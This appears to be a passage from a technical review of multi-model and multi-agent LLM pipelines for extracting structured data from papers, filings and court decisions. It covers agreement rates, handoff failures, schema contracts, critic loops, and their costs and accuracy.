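Unanimous agreement among four models is rarer than agreement between two, but not much more trustworthy. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonar Pro on 22 variables from 91 papers about AI in brain imaging. They sorted the variables into three levels of difficulty before the analysis.

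| Study | Models | Values compared | Agreement | Accuracy when the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | 391 from 17 papers | 87% | 94% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 384 from 8 papers | 89%, omitting shared errors | 88–92% |
| Sanlier and colleagues | Four models | 1,994 from 91 papers | 46%, all four | 86% by exact match, 95% by meaning |

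EviSearch's results imply a similar figure of about 94% for the cells it did not flag. All of these figures are much closer to the example with shared errors than to the one with independent errors.

Accuracy varied widely between fields, which the averages don't show. When all four models agreed, they matched the reference exactly on 96.6% of easy values, 73.2% of medium ones and 38.1% of hard ones, which called for judgements about a study's methods. The last figure comes from only 21 values, because the models rarely agreed on hard fields. Some of the mismatches were differences in wording, but hard fields still need checking even when the models agree.

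Sanlier and colleagues estimated that a team of reviewers would do about 59% less work if they accepted every unanimous answer, quickly checked answers on which three models agreed and reviewed the rest in full. They assumed, without timing it, that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review. This approach would also let through all the unanimous errors, which were 14.2% of the accepted values by exact match or 4.7% by meaning. Accepting unanimous answers only on easy fields would automate just 26% of values, but with an error rate of 3.4%.

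Disagreements also give reviewers a short list of answers to check against the paper, instead of a blank field to fill. All four models gave different answers for 345 values, and in 96% of these cases one of the answers had the right meaning.

### Disagreements that are not errors

A comparison program needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. In Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), *From API to Action*, four models extracted details of brain stimulation from the registry entries of 67 trials. For the part of the brain treated, pairs of models gave identical text only 48.6% of the time. When the researchers treated synonyms such as "M1" and "primary motor cortex" as equal, agreement rose to 93.9%. If the rule had required identical text, a reviewer would have had to check about half of the values in this field, although about 91% of the models' answers were right. EviSearch's review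 screen has a harder case, "ADT" (a hormone treatment) against "ADT alone". The extra word could matter, because many of the ADT trials combine it with other drugs.

Other disagreements point to a fault in the schema. In the drink-driving cases, Knap and colleagues found that human annotators also disagreed about the reason for the police check. Some classed erratic driving as a traffic violation and others as a sign of intoxication. Such cases need a new rule in the instructions, because a reviewer who settles them one at a time will produce an inconsistent dataset. After the researchers revised their instructions, the share of correct values rose from 52% to 70%, though they also revised the reference answers. EviSearch stores such corrections as notes and gives them to its agents in later runs.

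### Who settles the disagreement

Using a third model to settle disagreements costs less than using a human reviewer. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, had two models assess each study separately and a third decide only the disputed fields. The first two agreed on 90.5% of 15,998 cells, but the review stresses that this measures consistency, not accuracy. If 4.5% of the agreed cells were wrong, as in the example with shared errors, about 650 errors would never reach the third model. EviSearch's results also give little reason to expect much from a model in this role, since its reconciling agent did no better overall than its search agent.

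A human reviewer brings knowledge the models lack, but may defer to them. Vivekanantha and colleagues warn reviewers about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *QuanReview* (2026), a tool for settling differences between human and model annotations, shows the two candidates in random order under neutral labels to limit favouritism. A reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the model has to look at the text. EviSearch instead shows the verifier's mark next to the candidates, which is quicker to use but could sway the reviewer.

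Reviewing disagreements doesn't reveal the errors that the extractors share. In one of the 67 trials that Young and colleagues studied, patients received deep brain stimulation, which requires surgically implanted electrodes, alongside two non-invasive treatments. All four models classed the trial as non-invasive, even though each quoted the sentence that named the implant. Developers also need to check a sample of the agreed values to estimate how common such errors are. A random sample would probably have missed this trial, the only invasive one in the set, so it makes sense to look separately for rare answers that the models never give.

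## Errors that arise when agents pass work to each other

Two extractors that work separately can't pass errors to each other. In most other designs, one agent works from another's output, so a mistake or omission in that output can end up in the record. Overall scores don't show where this happens, so some researchers have read failed cases one by one.

### One pass against four agent designs

*CroissantMiner* compares its single prompt, described earlier, with four agent designs. Each system reads a paper and fills in the same 30 fields about the dataset the paper describes. Ten fields cover basic facts, such as name, licence and publisher. The other 20 cover responsible AI questions, such as who annotated the data and what biases it may have, and the answers are often scattered across the paper.

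In the ReAct design, one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, such as one that searches the paper, and decides when to stop. In the parallel specialists design, five agents each read the whole paper and fill a different group of fields, and a program merges their answers. In triage with critique, a small model predicts from the section headings which groups of fields the paper covers. An extractor then fills all 30 fields with supporting quotes, a second call tries again to fill empty fields that the paper likely covers, and a program deletes long answers whose quotes it can't find. In the last design, a locator picks passages for each group of fields, and the extractors receive only those passages.

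The scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from 88 test papers. The share of documented fields left empty counts only responsible-AI fields, and the cost is for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Design | Score, Sonnet 4.6 | Score, GPT-5.4 | Score, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Documented fields left empty | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.709 | 0.665 | 0.590 | 2.4% | $0.13 |
| ReAct | 0.652 | 0.631 | 0.582 | 13.4% | $0.26 |
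| Parallel specialists | 0.647 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 10.9% | $0.73 |
| Triage with critique | 0.624 | 0.557 | 0.436 | 14.8% | $0.21 |
| Locator then extractor | 0.566 | 0.502 | 0.448 | 12.9% | $0.20 |

The single pass had the highest score with all three models, though ReAct came within 0.008 of it with Gemini. With Sonnet, the locator design scored furthest below the single pass, and it is the only design whose extractors don't receive the whole paper.

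The way the researchers made the reference answers probably gave the single pass some advantage, because annotators corrected a draft that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single pass with the same prompt. When the researchers re-annotated ten papers starting from another model's drafts, the ranking stayed stable, but the new reference favoured the model that had written the drafts. The single pass also led with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which suggests that favouritism towards Claude models isn't the main explanation. However, all the single passes used the same prompt as the original draft, and that could still have given them an advantage.

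A little of the gap also comes from the scoring rules. Only 22 of the 88 papers state a licence, and the reference leaves the field empty for the rest, even if the dataset's web page gives one. With Sonnet, the three agent designs that could look up such pages scored 0.13 to 0.27 on this field, while the single pass and the specialists, which used only the paper, scored 0.42 and 0.48. Some of the licences counted as wrong may therefore be right, but because this is one field in 30, it lowered each design's overall score by at most 0.01.

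### What went wrong in 117 fields

The researchers then examined 117 responsible-AI fields where an agent design had scored lower than the single pass on the same paper, with both using Sonnet 4.6. A language model helped label the errors, and one researcher checked the labels.

| Error | ReAct | Parallel specialists | Triage with critique | Locator then extractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
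| Left empty although documented | 15 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 51 |
| Incomplete answer | 8 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 40 |
| Wrong detail | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Right answer marked down by the judge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fields examined | 30 | 30 | 27 | 30 | 117 |

Empty fields were the most common error for three designs. For the locator design, incomplete answers were the most common, as expected if a passage contains only part of the answer. For HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, the reference lists three data collection methods, but the extractor returned only web scraping because its supporting quote included the websites and not the other steps.

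These 117 fields show how the agents fail but not how often, because the researchers sampled only fields where the agents had lost. The agents left 51 of the 117 (44%) empty, compared with 11% to 15% of all documented responsible-AI fields. The researchers also included at most two fields of the same kind per design, so the sample underrepresents any kind that failed unusually often.

Some of these errors also occur without a handoff, evidently because spreading work over several steps can itself lose information. ReAct, which has only one agent, left fields empty more often than the specialists did. For 8 of its 15 empty fields, the missing information was in another field or in the agent's explanation of why it had left the field empty.

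### A taxonomy of multi-agent failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in a much wider range of work, including programming, maths and the use of apps. Six annotators read more than 150 traces (complete logs of a run) from five systems. When three of them first labelled the same traces independently, their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.24). They revised their definitions until agreement reached 0.88. This gave 14 kinds of failure in three categories. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled further traces, and its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.77.

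| Category | Examples | Share, April 2025 | Share, October 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking badly or not at all | 21.3% | 23.5% |

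The first set of shares comes from just over 200 traces. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* uses more than 1,600, but the category ranking stayed the same.

In the April version, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together made up less than 2% of failures. The method may undercount these failures, because a reader of a long log can easily miss a fact that an agent left out of its summary. The systems used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, and none of the tasks was structured extraction, so the shares are weak evidence of how common each failure is when agents fill records. Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and a different structure in ChatDev, a simulated software company, and raised its success by up to 15.6%, but they concluded that simple fixes aren't enough.

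The taxonomy also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures from GitHub projects into 65 types, and 63% of the failures fell into types with no counterpart among the taxonomy's 14. The paper still describes the older taxonomy as more detailed on coordination between agents.

### Tracing an error to one agent

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems that search the web and write reports with citations. In each, searchers collect material, researchers write notes from it, and an orchestrator assembles the report. When a sentence's citations don't support it, a language model checks whether the agent that wrote the sentence was faithful to its input and kept the citations. If the agent failed at either, the method attributes the error to that agent; otherwise, it repeats the check on the agent that supplied the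 input. The model's verdicts on single steps matched human annotators' verdicts for 76% of 50 sentences.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in finished reports were traced to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher. Yet the researcher made mistakes far more often, in 70.8% of its sampled sentences compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report, which may partly explain the difference. The tracing method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator's fault counts. The true share of report errors with an earlier cause could therefore be well above 15%.

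About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In an extracted record, a citation error corresponds to a value that may be right but has lost the link to its source. Agents that handled one document at a time were the most reliable in these systems. In AI-Q, 3.8% of passages copied from a single page were faulty, compared with 62% of summaries covering several pages.

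People also struggle to find the step where a failure began. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience all chose the same step in 74% of cases.

### Context lost in a summary

When agents revise a record repeatedly, they can switch between two readings of an ambiguous filing, overwrite correct values during conversation, or accept a false claim that they made a mistake. A single handoff can also damage a record, even without a critic.

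Suppose one agent reads an annual report and passes the next agent a summary that gives revenue as £412.6 million. The summary omits the report's note that this figure excludes a business sold in March. If the schema asks for revenue including that business, the second agent will enter the wrong figure with no sign that anything is missing.

The most direct remedy is to pass on the source text. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researcher agent's notes with passages from the pages it had cited, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information instead raised the share of supported claims to 69.6% and citation precision to 91.0%. The test covered 50 questions, and the averages for supported claims have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so some of the five-point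 gain could be due to chance.

A structured message may also survive summarising better than free text. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator 48 invented requests, each with two mandatory requirements. The orchestrator passed them to two workers and a merging agent, which made the final decision. All the agents used Qwen3 8B, a small model.

| Form of the message | Decisions that broke a requirement | The same, after another agent shortened the message |
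|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| JSON, one entry per requirement | 56.2% | 56.2% |

*Facts Without Rules* (2026) compared five forms of handoff, from free summaries to a typed schema, to see whether agents kept the restrictions on how others may use the facts. Chen and colleagues report that the schema did not reliably do better than free text. Shortening the message did no measurable harm when each requirement had its own entry, but more than half the decisions were still wrong.

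Information that an agent has worked out may be even harder to pass on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured a loss in all six models tested when an agent had to hand over rules it had discovered. An extractor that has learned how one company labels its tables would face the same problem.

### Values under the wrong field

A governance agent might list the audit firm under "advisers" while the finance agent, which read the same report, leaves the auditor field empty. The merged record contains the firm's name, but a database query on the auditor field returns nothing.

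In 5 of the 13 fields that the specialists in *CroissantMiner* left empty, the missing information appeared under another field. For example, according to one paper, graduate and undergraduate students collected its exam questions. Other specialists reported this under data collection and annotation, but the specialist responsible for describing the annotators left its field blank. ReAct made a similar mistake with SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. It reported under annotation analysis that crowdworkers had marked 2.6% of questions as unanswerable, but left the field for missing data empty.

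Single calls also misplace values. When annotators found fault with the single-pass drafts, the reason was information in the wrong section 19.5% of the time and made-up information 9.7% of the time.

Asking the specialists a second time for their empty fields didn't solve the problem in these cases. A final agent that compares the empty fields with the rest of the record might solve it. It would need only the record and the schema to notice most of the misplaced values, but nobody seems to have measured how many it would recover or how many correct values it would move by mistake.

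### Early errors accepted downstream

If an extractor wrongly labels 398.1 as the latest revenue, the next agent may use it to calculate growth, and a third may comment on the result. The rest of the record is then consistent with the wrong figure.

Errors can enter before the first agent starts. Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues warn that a truncated article or a garbled formula will affect every record made from it. *CroissantMiner* reports that one program for converting PDFs to text drops page headers and footers by default, although papers often print the venue and year there. On 30 papers, the missing text lowered the score on basic fields by about 0.10 with Sonnet 4.6 and 0.12 with GPT-5.4, almost entirely because of the publication date and the citation. Exporting the full text recovered nearly all of the loss.

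Newer models also accept what other agents tell them. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or companies and kept their files in separate environments. No agent in any run fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. Many could not have opened the other agent's files, whereas a critic in an extraction system can usually open the source. The result still suggests that developers should require this check in the orchestration rather than expect agents to do it unprompted. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting, where later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether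 the earlier evidence had any substance.

Another remedy is to have code check each result before the next stage uses it. *LatticeMind* (2026) tested this on physics simulations, using 23 deliberately difficult cases with three runs each. The model alone passed none. The system passed 58.0% when it had to list the required stages, files and handoffs in advance, 79.7% when a program could also reject faulty input, and 100% when it could repair and resubmit what the program had rejected. On the full benchmark, the repair step added 10 points instead of 20. Code has more difficulty catching errors in extraction when the wrong value is plausible.

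### Missing evidence read as absence

Suppose a locator sends the extractor the first 40 pages of a report, and the auditor's name is on page 41. The extractor correctly finds no auditor in those pages and returns null. That null looks the same as a correct null for a report that doesn't name the auditor.

The locator design in *CroissantMiner* left the collection period of a medical dataset empty, although the main description gives it as 2007 to 2024. The designs that read the whole paper also missed 11% to 15% of the documented fields, so narrow passages can't explain all the empty fields. Triage with critique missed the most. Its prompt told the model to fill a field only if the paper discussed it explicitly, and its program then deleted answers without a matching quote. These precautions probably also prevented some invented values.

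Software can also remove evidence before an agent sees it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, 2026) studied an agent that looks for faults in Linux logs. The largest prompt in 720 runs filled 5.75% of the context window, yet one field of the tool's output reached the model in only 4.7% of calls because the surrounding software had cut the text. In one real log, the cut removed all 128 records that showed the fault. The agent could still find the right answer when it had another way to reach it, which supports letting an extractor search the source as well as read what it receives.

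In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, agents also reported documents as missing without asking for them. A legal agent wrote that an expert's report was "not provided", although the file was held by another agent that it had never contacted.

A schema could distinguish between "the document does not give this" and "the pages I received do not give this". The second answer would send the extractor back to the source. This would be easy to add, but I know of no test of it.

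### Names, formats and units that drift

One agent might write revenue as 412,600 because the table is in thousands, while the next agent expects millions. Similar unit mistakes caused most of the large errors in the cardiology meta-analyses described earlier.

Field names can also change. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator tells a second agent what program to write, and that agent sees only the orchestrator's message. In one case, the message left out the field name "file_data". The resulting program looked for "content", "data" or "b64" instead and never read the contract it was supposed to review. Details lost in this way affected 29 of 292 programs (9.9%). The true rate may be higher, because the count excludes details that arrived after the second agent had written the code. On compliance reviews, the affected programs averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others.

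References can also lose their meaning outside the agent that created them. In another system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, final reports sometimes cited an agent's internal notes by number instead of citing the source documents. Agents with separate prompts may also define the same field differently. The annotators for *CroissantMiner* could not agree whether a dataset's publisher is its host, the paper's venue or the authors' institution. With Sonnet, the single pass scored 0.62 on this field and the specialists scored 0.06, perhaps because the specialists' prompt led them to interpret "publisher" differently. This field accounts for almost a third of the specialists' overall deficit.

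The usual remedy is a schema contract, which defines the messages that one agent may send to another. Code checks each message against the contract and rejects any that don't conform. For example, a contract can require a unit with every amount, so that an agent can't send 412,600 without "thousands of pounds".

Chen and colleagues tested a strict contract in which the orchestrator had to give, for each requirement, a verbatim quote and a condition that code could check. A program then tested the final decision against every condition and allowed one repair. With Qwen3 8B, the share of decisions that broke a requirement fell from 56.2% with plain JSON to 14.6% with the contract. The share of correct decisions rose only from 43.8% to 47.9%, because the system mostly refused to decide when it would otherwise have been wrong. With the stronger gpt-oss-20b, the contract lowered the share of correct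 decisions by 33 percentage points.

The contract was only as reliable as the requirements listed in it. Qwen had captured 85% of the requirements correctly, and when the researchers supplied a perfect list instead, no decision that broke a requirement got through. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) tested six ways to connect a model to a schema and found the same limit. Output that passed the schema check often still contained errors, especially in extraction and in questions about company policy.

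### Records duplicated or dropped in a merge

If two extractors read different chapters of a report, one may list a subsidiary as "Northway Ltd" and the other as "Northway Limited". A merge that compares exact names keeps both entries. A looser rule might combine them correctly but also drop the entry for a different company with a similar name.

*GUIDE* (Dalmia, Thoppanahalli et al., 2026) describes a system that extracts rules from companies' guideline documents. Each rule has a permanent identifier in a shared store, and agents can read or write it only through schema contracts. Another module looks for rules with similar meanings and checks whether they repeat or contradict each other. The baseline was a single pass over the same documents with the same model.

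| Measure | Single pass | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported rules | 15.7% | 3.2% |
| Duplicate rules | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Contradictory rules | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Rules that pass the structural checks | 93.2% | 99.1% |

The module removed 117 duplicates, or 3.0% of the system's 3,896 rules, and sent 113 contradictions (2.9%) to a person. The rates for GUIDE therefore seem to count the problems the module caught, not those left in the final set. If so, the earlier steps had already produced fewer duplicates than the single pass, and the comparison doesn't show which step was responsible. Dalmia and colleagues had no reference answers, so they can't say how many separate rules the module wrongly treated as duplicates.

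Dropped records are harder to notice because they leave nothing to inspect. The agents in the cardiology meta-analyses tended to drop studies that drew repeated objections. In the benchmark on company filings, the coders found coordination failures in the critic-editor loop but none in the chain. They may have counted records lost in the chain under other causes, such as a failure to link tables. A program could compare the number of records before and after each merge and require a reason whenever one disappears, but none of these studies measured the effect of such a check.

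A history of changes would help with both problems. GUIDE tracks rules across versions of a document and logs every reviewer's decision under the rule's identifier. In an extraction system, such a history could show which agent changed a value and let a program restore the earlier one. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on accuracy by running the same system with and without it.

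## What systems in use show about checking, cost and recovery

Developers who run several agents on real work can record things that most benchmarks leave out, such as how often a critic sends work back, what the retries cost and which errors users complain about. But they usually have no reference answers, so they can't tell how many values are right. They also rarely run a single model on the same documents, which they would need to do to find out whether one well-prompted call would have done as well.

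### One vendor's reasons for using several agents

Box, which stores documents for large companies, began using generative models in 2023 and at first extracted data with a single model call. Its chief technology officer recalls in *Building an Agentic Platform* (Kus, 2025) that this worked until customers sent harder documents, such as a 300-page lease with 300 fields. With too many fields, the model lost track of its instructions. Crossed-out words on scanned pages caused text recognition errors, which misled the model. Box added a judge that marked doubtful answers, but customers wanted the answers to be correct.

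Box then divided the work among agents. One step groups related fields, because separate requests for a contract's parties and their addresses could return three parties but only two addresses. Other steps compare results with page images or take a vote among models from different companies. The judge now sends doubtful answers back for another attempt. Kus also likes being able to fix a new problem by changing one prompt or adding one check.

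This is a vendor's account without reference answers or accuracy figures, so it explains Box's decision but doesn't show that the records improved. Kus says in *Unlocking Agent Creation*, the transcript of another talk, that the 300-page documents were too long for the models of the time. That reason is weaker now because current models accept much longer inputs. Box gives another reason in *Why enterprise-grade metadata extraction requires AI agents, not just LLMs*, which is that short, relevant extracts give more accurate and stable answers. This supports selecting passages and dividing up the fields, but neither requires a critic.

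### What 522 production sessions recorded

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a financial analysis system from their company, Isotopes AI. A planner writes a plan with acceptance criteria, and the user approves it. Other agents then write and run code. One critic checks the code, another checks charts, and a third compares the final output with the request. If a critic rejects the work, it goes back for another attempt. The code-writing agents and the critics use models from different companies.

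| Outcome | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No critic objected to the first attempt | 130 | 24.9% |
| Recovered by the code critic | 337 | 64.6% |
| Recovered by the chart critic | 7 | 1.3% |
| Recovered by the output critic | 7 | 1.3% |
| Approved by the critics but rejected by the user | 41 | 7.9% |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a success rate of 92.1%. The sessions had no reference answers, so a session counted as a success if the user did not reject the result, even if it contained a wrong figure that nobody noticed. Some of the 41 rejections were about taste, such as the colours in a chart. The true share of sessions with errors could therefore be higher or lower than the 7.9% that users rejected.

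"Recovered" has a similar limitation. It means that a critic rejected an attempt and a later one passed, but some of the rejected attempts may have been right. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues could not measure how often this happened. They argue that the loop corrects these false alarms because later attempts are eventually approved, but an approved answer can still be wrong.

A critic objected at least once in 75% of sessions, often to code with a syntax error or a misused function. That figure is not an error rate, so the paper's conclusion is wrong to say that the critics reduced the error rate from 75% to 7.9%. A single agent that ran its own code would see many of the same error messages and try again. To find out what the critics contributed, the developers could have a person grade the first attempt and the final result in a sample of sessions. They would also need to run a single model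 on the same requests, because the first attempt of one agent in a large pipeline may be worse than the answer of a model prompted to do the whole job.

Users rejected some results that the critics had passed, partly as a matter of taste, but also because the system had misunderstood the request or applied a standard method to an unusual case, such as a fiscal year with different start and end dates. The critics lacked the information they needed to detect these errors. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues regard the 7.9% as the practical minimum for automated checking, but asking the user earlier might prevent some of these errors. The system asked for missing documents or details in 30 sessions.

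### What the retries cost

In the 392 sessions with retries, the retries used 21.8% of the processing time and 38.6% of the credits that customers paid for, which added 63% to the cost of the first attempts. The full cost of checking was higher, because the 63% leaves out the critics' first round of checks, which added to the cost of every session.

Just 109 sessions, each with six or more extra attempts, used 68% of the credits spent on retries. Lowering the limit on attempts would save many of those credits, but Vijayaraghavan and colleagues don't report how many of these sessions ended in a result the user accepted, so a developer can't tell where to set the limit.

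### The invoice example

Much of the system's work is querying databases, calculating and drawing charts. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues don't say how many of the 522 sessions involved structured extraction, but they describe one that did. The system had to match nine PDF invoices from three suppliers with a company's expense report. Three of the eight steps extracted fields from the invoices, one for each supplier.

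The code critic found that the first attempts had missed the invoice numbers from a healthcare supplier, the issue dates from a telecoms company and the totals from a cloud provider. The extractor needed four attempts for the healthcare supplier and two for each of the others. The session took 12.8 minutes, and retries took up roughly 40% of that time. All three errors left a required field empty, which a short program could have detected without a model. The example includes no case in which the critic caught a plausible but wrong amount.

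A small test of the same task did have a reference answer, a discrepancy of $40 between the invoices and the expense report. A single agent found it in 6 of 10 runs and the multi-agent system in 18 of 20. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test). Every run used the same nine invoices, so the test is weak evidence about other documents. The multi-agent system took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with one to two minutes for the single agent.

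The researchers then asked the single agent to verify its answer in five runs where it had found the discrepancy. It changed three of the five correct answers to wrong ones. Because all five answers were already correct, the test could not show whether verification would correct wrong ones. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe these baselines as illustrative.

### Why a pass rate is not an accuracy rate

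*AgentCAT* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract data about catalysts from chemical engineering papers. One step copies passages that may be relevant to a field, and the next fills the field from those passages and their context. A review agent then marks each section of the record as a pass, a minor fix (for formatting) or a major error. A major error triggers another extraction, with hints about what went wrong.

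The system processed 733 papers, with six sections in each record. Of the 4,398 sections, the review agent passed 82.0%, marked 15.3% for minor fixes and marked 2.7% as major errors. Yang and colleagues had no reference values for these sections, so the percentages don't measure how often the review agent was right.

In the notation of the break-even condition, applied to sections instead of values, the share that the reviewer flags is

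e·d + (1 − e)·f

Very different error rates can produce the same 2.7%, as these invented cases show:

| Sections with a serious error (e) | Errors flagged (d) | False-alarm rate (f) | All sections flagged | Unflagged sections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 18.5% |

A reviewer that misses more errors passes more sections, so a rising pass rate can mean that checking has got worse. The terminal agents described earlier often passed wrong solutions, and AgentCAT's reviewer may share some of the extractor's errors because it seems to use the same model.

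The verdicts can still help developers decide where to look. The reviewer found 58 major errors in the sections on catalytic performance, about half the total, and only one in the sections on synthesis procedures. The performance sections may be harder to extract, or their errors may be easier for the reviewer to notice.

Yang and colleagues also had three chemical engineering experts rate the records of 20 randomly chosen papers from 1 to 10 for completeness, accuracy and readability. The paper gives scores for nine of these records, which average 9.3 for both completeness and accuracy. These ratings are better evidence than the reviewer's verdicts because they come from people who know the field. But the experts judged whole records and did not count errors field by field, so a score of 9.3 doesn't mean 93% of the values are right.

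Their comments show that a record can score highly and still have problems. One record scored 9.3 for completeness although it lacked some adsorption data and theoretical details. Another scored 9 for accuracy, with a note that the energy values still needed careful verification. A third had a description of the reaction pathway in the wrong section.

The expert ratings also can't validate the reviewer, because Yang and colleagues don't report its verdicts on the same 20 papers. At the average rate, only about three of the 120 sections in those papers would have major errors, too few to estimate how often the reviewer is right. A better test would have experts check a random sample of the sections it passed. If they found no serious errors in 300 of them, the developers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed sections had one.

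Yang and colleagues also didn't score a model working alone on these papers. They list five mistakes that Grok 3 made on one paper, such as assigning measurements of ammonia to methanol. They don't show what AgentCAT extracted from that paper, so readers can't tell whether it avoided the same mistakes.

### An experiment with court decisions

JAMEX tests several agents against a single prompt on real court decisions. It fills in a metadata sheet with seven fields, including the legal thesis, cited precedents and references to legislation. Three of the four researchers work at Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of the country's highest courts, but the results don't come from a system the court relies on. In the documentation for the *JAMEX* code, luizanisio (2026) calls it "not a final product" and says it was developed for the experiment.

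In *Agent Orchestration* (Batitucci, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a planner selects the fields, specialist agents extract them, and a validator checks the combined record against the schema and the court's manual. The validator can return a faulty field to the specialist that extracted it. The single prompt includes worked examples and the schema, and builds on one from the court's staff.

A model wrote the reference answer for each decision, using prompts from the court's indexing experts. The experts had checked only a sample while developing those prompts. GPT-5 scored the results against these references. Batitucci and colleagues acknowledge that the references could favour the single prompt, which resembles the prompts used to make them.

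The pilot used 300 decisions. The full test used 1,225 decisions and two versions of the agents. One version allowed up to two revisions, while the other allowed up to five and included more information about earlier requests for changes.

| Model | Pilot F1, single prompt → agents | Full test, up to two revisions | Full test, up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.833 → 0.927 | 0.892 → 0.932 | 0.892 → 0.872 |
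| Gemma 3 27B | 0.708 → 0.724 | 0.726 → 0.669 | 0.726 → 0.682 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.625 → 0.649 | 0.643 → 0.586 | 0.643 → 0.618 |

A developer who relied on the pilot alone would have overestimated the agents' advantage over a single prompt. The agents scored higher with all three models in the pilot, but in the full test they did so only with GPT-5, and only in the version with fewer revisions. Their lead with GPT-5 shrank from 9.5 points to 4.1, mainly because the single prompt scored higher than it had in the pilot.

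In the version with up to five revisions, the agents had higher recall but lower precision than the single prompt with every model. With GPT-5, recall rose from 0.920 to 0.930 while precision fell from 0.868 to 0.824. Precision on references to legislation fell from 0.951 to 0.574, which more than accounts for the overall drop in precision if all seven fields count equally. On auxiliary search terms, the agents raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.65. Using a specialist for the search terms and the single prompt for the legislation might therefore work better than either system alone, but Batitucci and colleagues didn't test this.

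The agents also failed more often. With GPT-5 and up to five revisions, they completed only 779 records, while the single prompt completed 1,216. The whole record was discarded if any agent returned an invalid response, timed out or ran out of revisions. The F1 of 0.872 covers only completed records and falls to 0.56 if the missing ones count as zero. A working system could avoid most of this loss by returning the single prompt's record whenever the agents fail, but this means paying for both.

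Even without such a fallback, the agents in the pilot used 2.3 times as many tokens as the single prompt with GPT-5, about the same ratio as between the loop and the chain on company filings. With the two Gemma models, they used 3.2 and 3.5 times as many, and their gains of less than three points disappeared in the full test.
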